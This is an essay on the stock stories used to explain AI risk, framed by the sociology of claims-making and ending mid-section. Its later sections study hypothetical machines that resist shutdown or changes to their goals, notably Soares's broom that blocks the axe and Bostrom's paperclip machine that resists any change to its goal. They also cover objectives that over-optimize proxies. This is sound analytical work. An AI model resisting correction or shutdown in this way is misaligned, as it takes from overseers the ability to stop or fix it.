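# The paperclip maximizer, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice as standard examples of AI danger

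## How social problems get their standard examples

Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have for years used a few short stories to explain the danger. A machine whose makers want paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then cannot eat. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the spell to stop it. In each story, somebody gets what he asked for and the result is a disaster, although nobody meant any harm. The writers know these stories are fictional and use them to show newcomers what sort of danger they have in mind.

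Campaigners against drunk driving, child abuse or a new drug also rely on single memorable cases, and sociologists have studied how they do it since the 1970s. Sociologists call the wider activity claims-making, which means persuading others that a condition is a problem and that someone should do something about it. A claims-maker may be a bereaved parent, a scientist, a charity, a senator or a company. At a minimum, according to *Making Sense of Social Problems* (Best and Harris, 2013), one person has to notice a situation, find it troubling and tell other people. Harm can go on for centuries without anyone doing this, and a society argues about a condition and acts on it only after somebody has pointed it out.

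### The parts of a claim

Joel Best, a sociologist at the University of Delaware, divided claims about social problems into grounds, warrants and conclusions, a scheme that textbooks still teach. In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, Best (1987) took these categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had devised them to study everyday argument, and applied them to an American campaign about missing children.

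Grounds are the statements about what is wrong. They usually include a definition, an example and a numerical estimate. The definition names the problem and sets out what it covers. The example presents one case to the audience. The estimate may be a count of cases, a rate of growth, or a claim that the problem can affect any family in any part of society.

Warrants are the reasons for caring about a problem. Claims-makers appeal to values the audience already holds, such as the innocence of children, the right to safety or the duty to repair a law that does not work. The textbook chapter *Making Social Problems* draws on another sociologist, Donileen Loseke, to argue that some victims attract more sympathy than others. People sympathize more readily with a hard-working student who is harmed through no fault of her own than with a drug user, however badly he has suffered.

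Conclusions are demands, such as a new law, a research budget, a boycott, or a change in what parents teach their children. An audience can accept the grounds and the warrants and still reject the conclusions. For example, a voter may believe that children disappear and care deeply about it, but still oppose giving the police new powers.

### Two senses of typification

The essays in Best's *Images of Issues* (1989), on subjects from AIDS to drunk driving in Finland, also share the idea that the way claims-makers typify a problem affects how officials and the public respond. To typify a problem is to present it as a particular kind of problem, and claims-makers do this in two ways.

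Campaigners can assign a problem to a class that the audience already knows, and call it medical, criminal, moral or technical. Best and Harris's volume illustrates this with public drunkenness, which some communities regard as normal and others have called a sin, a crime or an illness. Each label implies a different cause and remedy for the same behaviour. If drunkenness is a sin, the drinker has given in to temptation and needs prayer or spiritual counsel. If it is a crime, he needs punishment, and if it is an illness, he needs treatment. Best (2015), in *Beyond Case Studies*, describes how campaigners exploit this by borrowing a label that has already won acceptance. People who hear that a new condition is a form of discrimination will apply what they know about other forms, including their causes and remedies.

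Claims-makers can also typify a problem with a typifying example, a single case or story that they present as showing what the problem is like, whether or not it is typical. Most people have no direct experience of most social problems, so they picture a problem through whatever case they know.

The example often determines what kind of problem people take an issue to be, without anyone having to argue for it. If a speaker on drunkenness begins with a man who has lost his job, ruined his liver and cannot stop drinking, the audience thinks about clinics. If she begins with a driver who killed a child on the way home from a bar, it thinks about prison. In both cases she hasn't said whether drunkenness is a disease or an offence, so listeners who would have disputed either claim have nothing to object to.

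### Why the example is seldom typical

Few campaigners illustrate a problem with an ordinary case, although one would better inform people about what is typical. Claims compete with one another and with the rest of the news, and Best argued in a chapter for van Haaften, Jansen and colleagues' *Bending Opinion* (2011) that this competition rewards alarm. He was writing about warnings of the future, where the most ghastly forecast is the most likely to be heard, but people who campaign about present problems face much the same pressure. He did not accuse them of bad faith. An advocate can sincerely believe in a danger and still find that only its worst version gets attention.

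Extreme cases also make better warrants, because ordinary cases tend to be morally ambiguous. When a stranger murders a six-year-old, listeners don't wonder whether the child was at fault. A fifteen-year-old who leaves home after a fight with his stepfather is also a missing child, but listeners will wonder what the fight was about and may side with the stepfather.

The choice of example then affects how people understand the rest of the claim. They infer the definition of the problem from the case they remember, and may not realise that the official definition covers much more. When they hear that there are a million instances, they imagine a million like the one they know. They also judge a proposed remedy by whether it would have saved that particular victim, so a measure that would help most people in the category but would not have helped the famous victim seems irrelevant.

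### The missing-children campaign

All of this happened in the campaign that Best studied. Between 1979 and 1982 a few American boys disappeared, and the whole country followed their cases. APM Reports' *Stranger Danger* (2016) describes three: Etan Patz, aged six, in New York; Adam Walsh, also six, whose abductor murdered him in Florida; and Johnny Gosch, aged twelve, in West Des Moines, Iowa. "Missing children" became the name of a social problem at about the same time, around 1981 according to *Best Rhetoric in Claimsmaking*, a set of lecture notes on Best's study.

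The name covered three situations with little in common. Some of the children had run away, others had been taken by a parent in defiance of a custody order, and a small number were victims of strangers. According to the same notes, organisations for searching parents already existed, mainly for custody cases, but the press and the government had shown little interest in them until they tied their cause to kidnapping. Best (1994), in a reprint of *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, says that groups such as Child Find, a charity that helps to look for missing children, found it useful to link their work to the widespread sympathy for parents whose children had been abducted by strangers.

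So the campaign defined missing children broadly but used a narrow example. Activists said that as many as 2 million children went missing each year. They put abductions by a parent without custody at about 100,000, and abductions by strangers at anywhere from 4,000 to 50,000. Even the highest figure for strangers is only 2.5 percent of the 2 million, yet opinion polls found that most people thought strangers were responsible for most cases. The public had combined the large total, which came from runaways, with the image of a missing child that came from Adam Walsh.

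Best (1989), in *Dark Figures and Child Victims*, then checked the figures against records from the FBI and other agencies, homicide cases and reports of unidentified remains. There was no single authoritative count, and each body had compiled its data according to its own definitions and habits, but the sources pointed to the same conclusion. Best found no evidence for 50,000 abductions by strangers a year, or for the 5,000 unidentified bodies of children that campaigners had also mentioned. He put the gravest cases, in which the child died or stayed missing for a long time, at possibly 200 to 600 a year. The figure of 50,000 is about 80 to 250 times as high, but Best acknowledged that part of the gap is a matter of definition, because counting every brief abduction by someone outside the family gives a larger total than counting only murders and long disappearances.

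The warrants hardly needed stating, but campaigners spoke of children as priceless and blameless and described the evils that awaited a missing child. Best sorted the campaigners' conclusions into awareness, prevention and social control, and these followed the example closely. By the mid-1980s photographs of missing children were on milk cartons, grocery bags and billboards, and toy shops and fast-food restaurants gave out advice on avoiding abduction. Congress acted, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened. *Etan, Jacob, Megan, Amber, and Adam* (2019) records that President Reagan proclaimed May 25 National Missing Children's Day in 1983, in honour of Etan Patz. Four of the five names in that title were later used for American statutes and alert systems.

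Advice about strangers is of little use to a teenager who has left a violent home and needs somewhere safe to sleep. It does not help a mother whose former husband has driven their daughter to another state, and who needs a court there to enforce the custody order. Many more children were in those situations than were abducted by strangers. If a runaway or a custody dispute had been the standard example, people would have thought first of providing shelter or enforcing custody orders across state lines.

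The campaigners were right that the system for finding missing children was failing, whatever the true numbers were. *Etan, Jacob, Megan, Amber, and Adam* also notes that when Etan Patz disappeared, federal, state and local police did not coordinate their searches for missing children, and families had no central office to turn to. Parents of runaways needed such an office as much as anyone. An unrepresentative example can draw attention to a real failing and still mislead people about how common the worst cases are and who is responsible for them.

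The picture also lasted. The University of South Carolina's *Climate of fear* (2016) reports research by Moscowitz, who traces the present American preoccupation with missing children to the cases of a few boys in the 1970s and early 1980s, including Patz and Walsh, even though a parent or guardian is much more likely than a stranger to take a child. She connects the preoccupation with anxieties at a time when divorce was becoming common and judges were deciding where children should live. In the 1920s, by contrast, the typical kidnapper in the news was a criminal who wanted a ransom. If she is right, the cases that become famous depend partly on what the audience already feared, so campaigners have less freedom to choose a standard example than the anatomy of a claim would suggest.

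### Atrocity tales, formula stories and landmark narratives

Sociologists have several related terms for such stories. One is the atrocity tale, a typifying example based on a real and shocking case with identifiable victims. Bromley, Shupe and Ventimiglia used the term in 1979, in an article on the Unification Church and what they called the social construction of evil, and scholars of new religious movements adopted it. *Apostates and the Legitimation of Repression* (1989) treats the stories of former members, whom "deprogrammers" had talked out of their faith, as a foundation of the anti-cult movement. It faults scholars for criticising such testimony far more often than they studied it.

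The mass deaths at Jonestown in Guyana in 1978 became the anti-cult movement's most powerful example. *Godwin's Law and Jones' Corollary* argues that Jonestown turned the Peoples Temple, the group that had settled there, into the model of an evil cult and silenced people who wanted to make distinctions among new religions. Its most serious charge is that in 1993 the FBI, under pressure from anti-cult campaigners, treated the Branch Davidians in Texas as though they were planning a second Jonestown. Historians give other reasons for how that siege ended, and the charge comes from one side of a long quarrel. The charge still illustrates the risk when officials classify a new case by its likeness to a famous one.

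In *Constructing People*, Loseke describes how many claims from many people add up to a "formula story", a single story with a recognisable victim and villain. "The stranger who snatches a child" is a formula story, and the Patz and Walsh cases are two examples of it. Because the plot is already familiar, the next case needs little explanation. Reporters and police know which details to look for, and a case without a recognisable villain may not make the news.

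A landmark narrative is an account of one event that people come to treat as the defining instance of a problem. The sociologist Lawrence Nichols introduced the term in a study of how coverage of the Bank of Boston shaped the American understanding of money laundering. A landmark narrative differs from a typifying example mostly in how widely it is recognized. Any speaker can offer an example, but an event becomes a landmark when reporters, officials and rival campaigners all refer back to it, including those who dislike the lesson that others draw from it.

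The paperclip story is a typifying example and may by now be a landmark among people who write about AI, but it is not an atrocity tale, because it has no real victims.

### Claims, truth and AI

This analysis does not settle whether a claim is true. Best and Harris's volume states that calling a statement a claim implies neither belief nor disbelief. The sociologist first collects the competing claims and asks who makes them and what causes, villains and solutions they propose. Determining which claim is correct then requires a different kind of evidence. Best's study of the missing-children campaign's rhetoric could not have shown him that the figure of 50,000 was wrong. He learned that from police and homicide records.

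Best's chapter for van Haaften and colleagues makes the same point by comparing climate scientists' warnings with the belief that the Mayan calendar foretold the end of the world in 2012. He observed that the arguments over both took a similar form, in which advocates said the trouble would be large, likely and soon, and sceptics doubted all of it. He added that few people give the two forecasts equal weight, and they are right not to, since the climate warnings rest on measurements. If a warning is vivid or resembles others that came to nothing, that is only a reason to check it.

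The same chapter briefly mentions AI. Best listed "a robot uprising" among technological fears, between the computer failures expected in the year 2000 and self-copying nanomachines that would smother the planet. The phrase is itself a typification. Rebels have grievances, so "uprising" suggests that the machines resent their masters and that the remedy is to keep them down. Researchers who worry about advanced AI mostly have a different problem in mind, and they use two terms for it.

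An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. It need not be hostile, powerful, or broken in any ordinary sense. A chatbot that is trained to give honest advice but learns to flatter people instead is misaligned, although the harm may be slight. A system is superintelligent when it far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Either condition can occur without the other. The gravest warnings are about systems that meet both conditions, because they would pursue the wrong goal and people could no longer stop them.

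No one has met such a system, so audiences depend on vignettes, short invented or traditional stories, even more than Americans in the 1980s depended on the news for their idea of kidnapping. The sociology of claims-making supplies three questions to ask of any such vignette:

- What kind of problem will listeners think they have been hearing about? It might be a technical fault, a careless wish, a crime, a revolt or a failure of government.
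- Who is at fault: the person who gave the order, the company that built the machine, the machine, or nobody?
- Which remedy seems to follow? Someone who hears a story about a badly worded command will want better wording. Someone who hears about a firm that rushed a machine into use will want a law, and a third listener may decide that nobody should build the machine at all.

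## King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and other tales of wishes gone wrong

Most of the stories told as warnings about AI are older than computers, and some go back to antiquity. In them, somebody asks a supernatural power for something, gets it and regrets it. Writers on AI mainly use King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, the monkey's paw and the genie. They often cite these four tales together, and commentators applied them again to real incidents in 2026. But the tales differ in what goes wrong and in the remedy a listener is likely to think of.

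### What goes wrong in each tale

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, King Midas of Phrygia takes in Silenus, a lost and drunken old companion of the god Bacchus. In thanks, Bacchus offers Midas any gift he likes, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He tries the power on a twig, a stone and an apple, and is delighted. But at dinner the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to gold in his mouth. He begs Bacchus to take the gift back, and the god sends him to wash it off in a river. Other versions are harsher. Aristotle mentions a Midas who died of hunger, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) also opens with a Midas who starves. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's retelling for children from the 1850s, the king has a small daughter who turns to gold when he kisses her.

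Midas's wish leaves out most of what he cares about. He wants gold, but he also wants to eat and, in Hawthorne's version, to hold his daughter. The wording is unambiguous, and Bacchus grants exactly what Midas asked for.

The Greek satirist Lucian told the story of the apprentice in the second century, in *The Lover of Lies*. A traveller called Eucrates meets an Egyptian magician who can dress a broom or a pestle in clothes, say a spell over it and send it to fetch water. Eucrates overhears the spell and tries it on a pestle while the magician is out. The pestle brings water until the house floods. Eucrates doesn't know how to turn it back, so he chops it in two with an axe, and then both halves carry water. The magician comes home, turns them back into wood and leaves Eucrates for good. Goethe's ballad of 1797 replaced the traveller with a boy apprentice and the pestle with a broom. In Disney's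 *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice, and every splinter of the broom becomes a new broom with its own buckets.

The apprentice can start the broom but can't stop it. His order is sensible, because the house needs water, and for the first few trips the broom does just what he hoped. The harm comes only after the tub is full, when the broom keeps fetching water.

"The Monkey's Paw", a horror story that W. W. Jacobs published in 1902, is about an English couple who acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes. The husband asks for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him, and that the company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back and hear something knocking at the door in the dark, and the father uses the last wish to send it away. The couple got the money they wanted, but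 in a way they would never have accepted. Nothing was wrong with the money itself, so to prevent this they would have had to put a condition on how it reached them.

The genie varies more from story to story. The one in Aladdin's lamp does as he is told. The one in "The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *Arabian Nights*, has spent centuries in a sealed jar and has vowed to kill whoever lets him out, so the fisherman has no chance to wish for riches. In modern jokes, the genie grants a wish according to its wording, so a man who asks for a quiet house goes deaf.

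Such a genie may be literal and have found an easy way to satisfy the words, with no idea that the man will mind. Or he may be hostile, and understand the man perfectly but pick the reading that will hurt him most. Better wording is some protection against a literal genie but nearly useless against a hostile one, who will keep looking for a loophole until he finds it.

### Wiener's article and Samuel's reply

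Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought these tales into the debate about machines. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago, and the following May he adapted the lecture for the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common assumption that machines can produce only what people have put into them and that people can therefore step in whenever they like.

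Wiener pointed out that some machines already learned. IBM had a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Machines were also so fast that people might not understand what one was doing until it had finished. He compared the operator, who could change the machine's course but might not know that it needed changing, to a patient with sound muscles who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position.

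Wiener illustrated this with the apprentice, who might have drowned before finding the stopping spell if he had had to look it up in his master's library. He then gave a modern example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also mentioned the fisherman's genie and retold "The Monkey's Paw". In a conclusion that writers on AI still quote, he said that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

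Four years later, Wiener discussed the same three tales at greater length in *God and Golem, Inc.* He observed that the apprentice in Goethe's poem escapes only because the poet sends the magician home. He thought Jacobs had carried the idea to its logical end, since nobody rescues the couple. Magic is literal-minded, he wrote, and grants what people ask for, whatever they meant by it. He expected the same of machines that learn. A machine that plays a war game to win would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. He feared that the planners of atomic war would make the same mistake as Jacobs's couple, who wished for £200 without specifying that their son must live. Midas appears in neither the 1960 article nor the book's chapter on magic, but later writers have paired him with Wiener's words so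 often that readers may assume he does.

The fisherman's jinni fits Wiener's account badly. It wants to kill the fisherman, who has made no request for it to misread. By including it, Wiener made his warning look like a claim that machines might bear people ill will.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer who had lost to the checkers machine, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will. Unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what somebody has put in. If it appears to have intentions, they are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

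This is a good answer to anyone who fears a hostile genie. It doesn't answer the worry raised by the broom or the paw, because neither needs a will of its own to do harm. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes how that harm could come about. A programmer specifies a goal and a method for finding the steps towards it, and the method turns up a step that he never thought of and would have forbidden. The result came entirely from the programmer, in Samuel's sense, even though he didn't want it.

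Some of those who worry most about AI now accept Samuel's premise. Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, when he gave a talk at Google titled *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). He dismissed the idea that an AI system might stop following its program or develop a humanlike desire for power. He said the system is its source code and does only what follows from running it. He still worried, because programmers can write down the wrong objective.

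Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) praised the Wiener of the early 1950s as level-headed and complained that he had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought the fears had proved largely unjustified and that people who repeated them were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also quoted with approval Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of machines were those of our own stupidities in material form. A badly chosen wish is one such stupidity, so the two men were closer than Samuel's tone suggests, though they disagreed about how much damage it could do when a fast machine carried it out.

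### Russell's King Midas problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, made Midas the usual name for this difficulty. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he used the term "King Midas problem" for cases in which people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they value, and the machine achieves it. He also invented modern versions of the story.

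In one such story, people ask a very capable machine to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature, comes up with millions of compounds that might work, and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test all the compounds at once. In another, which Russell has told in interviews, people ask a machine to return carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to its pre-industrial level. It works out that the easiest way is to get rid of the people who produce it. If its makers forbid that, it persuades people to have fewer children until there is nobody left.

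The cancer story is closer to "The Monkey's Paw" than to Midas, because a cure for cancer is good and only the means of getting it are monstrous. In the carbon-dioxide story, unlike in any of the old tales, the makers get a second attempt at the wording. They notice the worst outcome and rule it out, but the machine then finds the next easiest way to the same goal, which they could rule out only if they thought of it first.

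Russell has also put the point more technically, in a passage that Soares quoted in his talk. If an objective depends on only *k* of a situation's *n* variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. This happens because the variables compete for the same resources, so the system can nearly always do a little better on the objective by taking a little more from the variables that the objective omits.

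### The arithmetic of gold

People who build AI systems can rarely write down everything they want, so they give a system a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what they want. Clicks may stand in for whether a reader found an article worthwhile, and the number of tests a program passes may stand in for whether it works. Midas's wish was also a proxy objective, with gold standing in for a good life.

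A small calculation shows how such a proxy fails. Suppose that Midas has 12 units of effort to divide among gold (*g*), food (*f*) and company (*c*), and that his life is worth

ln *g* + ln *f* + ln *c*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm is a standard way to express diminishing returns. Going from one unit of food to two adds as much value as going from four to eight, and as food shrinks towards nothing, its logarithm falls without limit. No amount of gold can then make up for it, because there are only 12 units to go round.

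| What the god maximizes | Gold | Food | Company | Value to Midas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three goods | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| Gold, but at least 1 unit of each other good | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Gold, but at least 0.1 of each | 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.14 |
| Gold, but at least 0.01 of each | 11.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −6.73 |
| Gold alone | 12 | 0 | 0 | no lower bound |
| Gold and food | 6 | 6 | 0 | no lower bound |

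If Midas guarantees himself one unit each of food and company, he lives, but his life is worth much less than it could be because everything beyond those minimums goes to gold. In the last row, he remembers to ask for food but forgets company, and he ends up as badly off as the original Midas because that one omission is enough to ruin him.

Midas's wish makes him better off at first, so the early results give him no warning of the later harm. Suppose he starts with 1 unit of gold and 5.5 units of each of the other two goods, which is worth 3.41 to him. As the god moves effort into gold, the value rises until it reaches 4.16, when he has equal amounts of all three. Beyond that point, more gold makes him worse off.

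Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Russell's research centre at Berkeley, proved general results of this kind. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't go. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

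That need not be a disaster, as the paper notes, since the floor may be tolerable. Its second theorem identifies when optimizing the proxy will eventually leave the human below any given level of value, however low, if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the feasible states worth at least a given amount always form a closed and bounded set. In plainer terms, no attribute can run off to infinity in either direction while the total value stays up. The Midas example meets this condition if each good is measured by its logarithm.

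The condition matters because some trades are harmless. If Midas valued his life at *g* + *f* + *c*, with no diminishing returns, then 12 units of gold would be worth as much to him as 4 of each good, and his wish would have left him no worse off. A rich man is nearly in this position, since he can buy bread with his gold. The myth works because any bread Midas buys turns to gold as well. So the King Midas problem is serious when the proxy omits things that success on it can't restore, such as a life, a climate or people's trust in one another.

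The paper's own example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers have the system maximize only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the system lowers diversity and well-being equally to raise the other two, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, less than at the start, when revenue and engagement quality are near 7 and the others are at zero. The model shows that true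 value can rise at first and still end up lower than it began, but it can't show that any actual company's feed has passed its peak.

Midas might try to avoid all this with a more detailed wish. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much detail he would need. They considered a fixed objective that judges an agent by the outcomes it brings about, as when a designer rewards a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. They measured how many bits of information about the designer's real preferences go into that objective. Under conditions they consider natural, they proved that a sufficiently capable agent is safe only if the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. The result holds whether a programmer writes the objective by hand or fits a neural network to people's choices between alternatives.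 The proof assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a Midas who can change his wish after seeing its effects.

### The broom's calculation

Soares used the sorcerer's apprentice scene from *Fantasia* to explain why even a limited task can lead to unlimited effort. Midas asked for as much gold as he could touch, so a listener may conclude from his story that the trouble lies in asking for too much. The apprentice's order seems much safer because a tub can only hold so much water.

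Soares supposed that Mickey writes a computer program and has the broom run it. The slides for his talk, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, give the program a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program works out the expected score of each action, then chooses one that scores about as high as any it can find in the time available. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk that inspired Soares's, gave a robot the same scoring rule and remarked on how harmless it looks. The rule concerns a single cauldron, whereas an order never to let a human being come to harm would require a machine to manage everything everywhere.

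The program can't be certain that the cauldron is full, however. The cauldron may leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. If *p* is the probability that it is full, the expected score is

1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*.

So the program is maximizing a probability, which can always get closer to 1. If *p* is 0.999 when the water first reaches the brim, and each further bucket removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the next three buckets raise the expected score by 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.000009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the score includes no penalty for adding more water, even if the broom floods the floor or drowns the apprentice.

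If Mickey had subtracted 0.0005 from the broom's score for each bucket, it would have fetched one more and stopped, since the second would have raised its expected score by only 0.00009. He left out that penalty and, as Soares pointed out, many other things he cared about. A penalty on buckets would only partly solve the problem, because it wouldn't stop the broom from using some other spare resource to make sure the cauldron was full, for example by building a second broom to guard it. Mickey wanted a broom that would do the job without trying too hard, but Soares's point was that maximizing an expected score includes no such limit on effort.

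This reasoning applies to a machine that estimates probabilities and maximizes an expected score. Most machines that fill things do neither. The float in a toilet cistern, for example, rises with the water and shuts the valve without estimating the probability that the cistern is full. A skeptic of the broom example can fairly ask whether future AI systems will be more like Soares's program or more like a sophisticated float valve. The calculation doesn't settle that question, but it does show that giving a maximizer a small task isn't enough to keep its efforts small.

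Soares also discussed the axe, which Wiener had left out of both his retellings. He treated Mickey's attempt to destroy the broom as an attempt to shut the program down. Suppose the program's expected score is 0.999 if it carries on and 0.6 if Mickey stops it now. Blocking the axe then raises the expected score by 0.399, far more than any bucket of water would, so a program that maximizes its score would block the axe even without a fear of death.

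A suspend button could change the program's goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended, but the program would then have an incentive to influence whether Mickey presses it, and may try to bring about whichever goal is easier to achieve. Designers can remove that incentive by adjusting the scores so that the program's expected score is the same whether or not he presses the button. The program then behaves as if nobody will ever press it, so it has no incentive to keep the button working and might delete the button's code as useless. Soares wanted a button that works, that the system has no incentive to press or to prevent anyone from pressing, and that the system will keep in working order. In a 2017 talk, he said that he and his colleagues had not found a way to get all three at once.

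### Where the tales mislead

The danger that the Midas story is used to illustrate doesn't depend on greed, but children who hear the story learn that greed is wrong. In claims-making terms, it typifies the problem as a moral one and blames the wisher for wanting too much. If Midas had asked out of charity that everything he touched should turn to medicine, he would still have starved. Russell's cancer researchers have the best of motives, and the couple in "The Monkey's Paw" ask for a modest sum. The paperclip maximizer has an advantage here because hardly anyone craves paperclips, so readers are less likely to take it as a lesson about greed.

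Soares said it was too early to worry about the wrong people getting hold of advanced AI, since nobody yet knew how to get a good result from it even with good intentions. Wiener, by contrast, condemned people who use automation for personal profit, or who hand a decision to a machine to avoid answering for it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he called this the sin of sorcery. His complaint has some force even if a goal can be incomplete whatever its author's motives, because an author in a hurry to make money may spend less time looking for what he left out.

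The apprentice is blamed instead for being lazy and meddling with things above his station, and Wiener's magician gives him "a good wholesome scolding". A listener may well decide that powerful tools are safe in the hands of experts. Soares thought the problem was that nobody was an expert yet, including the people writing the objectives for AI.

Magic also misleads by supplying unlimited ability from the start. Bacchus doesn't have to learn how to make gold, so the story doesn't show that the danger depends on how capable the wish-granter is. In the model that Marklund and colleagues built, the harm comes from capability. They compare two robots. One acts at random, like an untrained neural network, and probably falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a goal unrelated to what its designers want, and it may rearrange the world beyond recognition. They also say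 that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective were benign, and that designers could typically correct the objective afterwards.

Samuel was right in 1981 that computers had done little damage, but most of them could do very little without detailed instructions, and on this model weak machines are harmless whatever their goals. Their good record was therefore little evidence about stronger ones. By the same reasoning, people can avoid disaster by limiting a system's capabilities, and Marklund and colleagues show that the right limit makes the results valuable as well as safe. The wishing tales don't suggest this remedy, which for Midas would mean asking Bacchus for a weaker touch.

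Magic also gives people exactly what they ask for, at least in the first three tales, those of Midas, the apprentice and the couple with the paw, so a listener will look for the mistake in the wording. Developers give a modern AI system its goals by training it, not by stating them. Soares warned that training can leave the system with a goal that resembles the intended one during training and departs from it later. He compared this to evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. None of the old tales includes anything like this, such as a broom that seems for years to have the goal of fetching water but turns out to have had a different one.

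The apprentice's master comes home in time in Lucian, Goethe and Disney, and Bacchus relents in Ovid. These endings reassure the audience that someone can stop the magic. Wiener noticed how much the stories depend on this rescue and preferred Jacobs for leaving it out. In his own proposals, he tried to keep a person in the process from the start. He wouldn't ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over, and he wanted a human expert to judge the work of translating machines as they learned. He had less faith in devices that make a machine fail safely, because they protect only against dangers that somebody has already recognized.

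Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some support to staying involved. When the human in their model can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals to reflect how the world has changed, the human gains value even on pessimistic assumptions about how the robot behaves in between. Midas, for example, could have changed his wish once he got hungry. But the robot in the model accepts each new objective without resistance, whereas Soares's broom would have had a reason to stop Mickey from changing its program.

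## The paperclip maximizer: first versions, two meanings and later retellings

The paperclip maximizer is far younger than the wishing tales. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, both wrote in 2003 about a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Neither gave the version that most people know, in which somebody tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible and it sacrifices everything else to do so.

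### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known text is a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in life extension and other future technologies. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He wrote that he would have been less disturbed if he had expected hostile AIs to have anything more than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to people only because they judge it by their whole human moral outlook. He didn't explain how a machine would acquire the goal.

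Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) followed that summer, at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August. The paper mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom argued there that people shouldn't expect a superintelligence to have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no desire to rebel, or it might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

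He returned to the example when he discussed what could go wrong. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only a select group. Or well-meaning programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine might then turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. A subtler mistake could produce what he called a false utopia, a world that people today might find desirable but that has lost something essential to human flourishing. He ended the passage by warning that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it.

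Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom played down the danger of bad wording, even though that warning makes the machine sound like another Midas story. He thought people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they meant by a request, so they wouldn't always need an exact definition. He was much more worried about the machine's top-level goal. A machine with the goal of helping people will look for the meaning behind a clumsy request, but one with the goal of making paperclips may have no reason to act on the request even if it understands it just as well.

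Bostrom proposed giving the machine philanthropic values, in an explicit structure with one clearly identified goal at the top. He expected it to keep those values for the same reason that the paperclip machine would keep its dangerous goal, which is that changing a goal makes the present one less likely to be achieved. He wrote that a true friend does not try to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you.

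He also concluded that developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would probably minimize overall risk, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Many people who tell the paperclip story today want AI development to slow down.

### Who thought of it first

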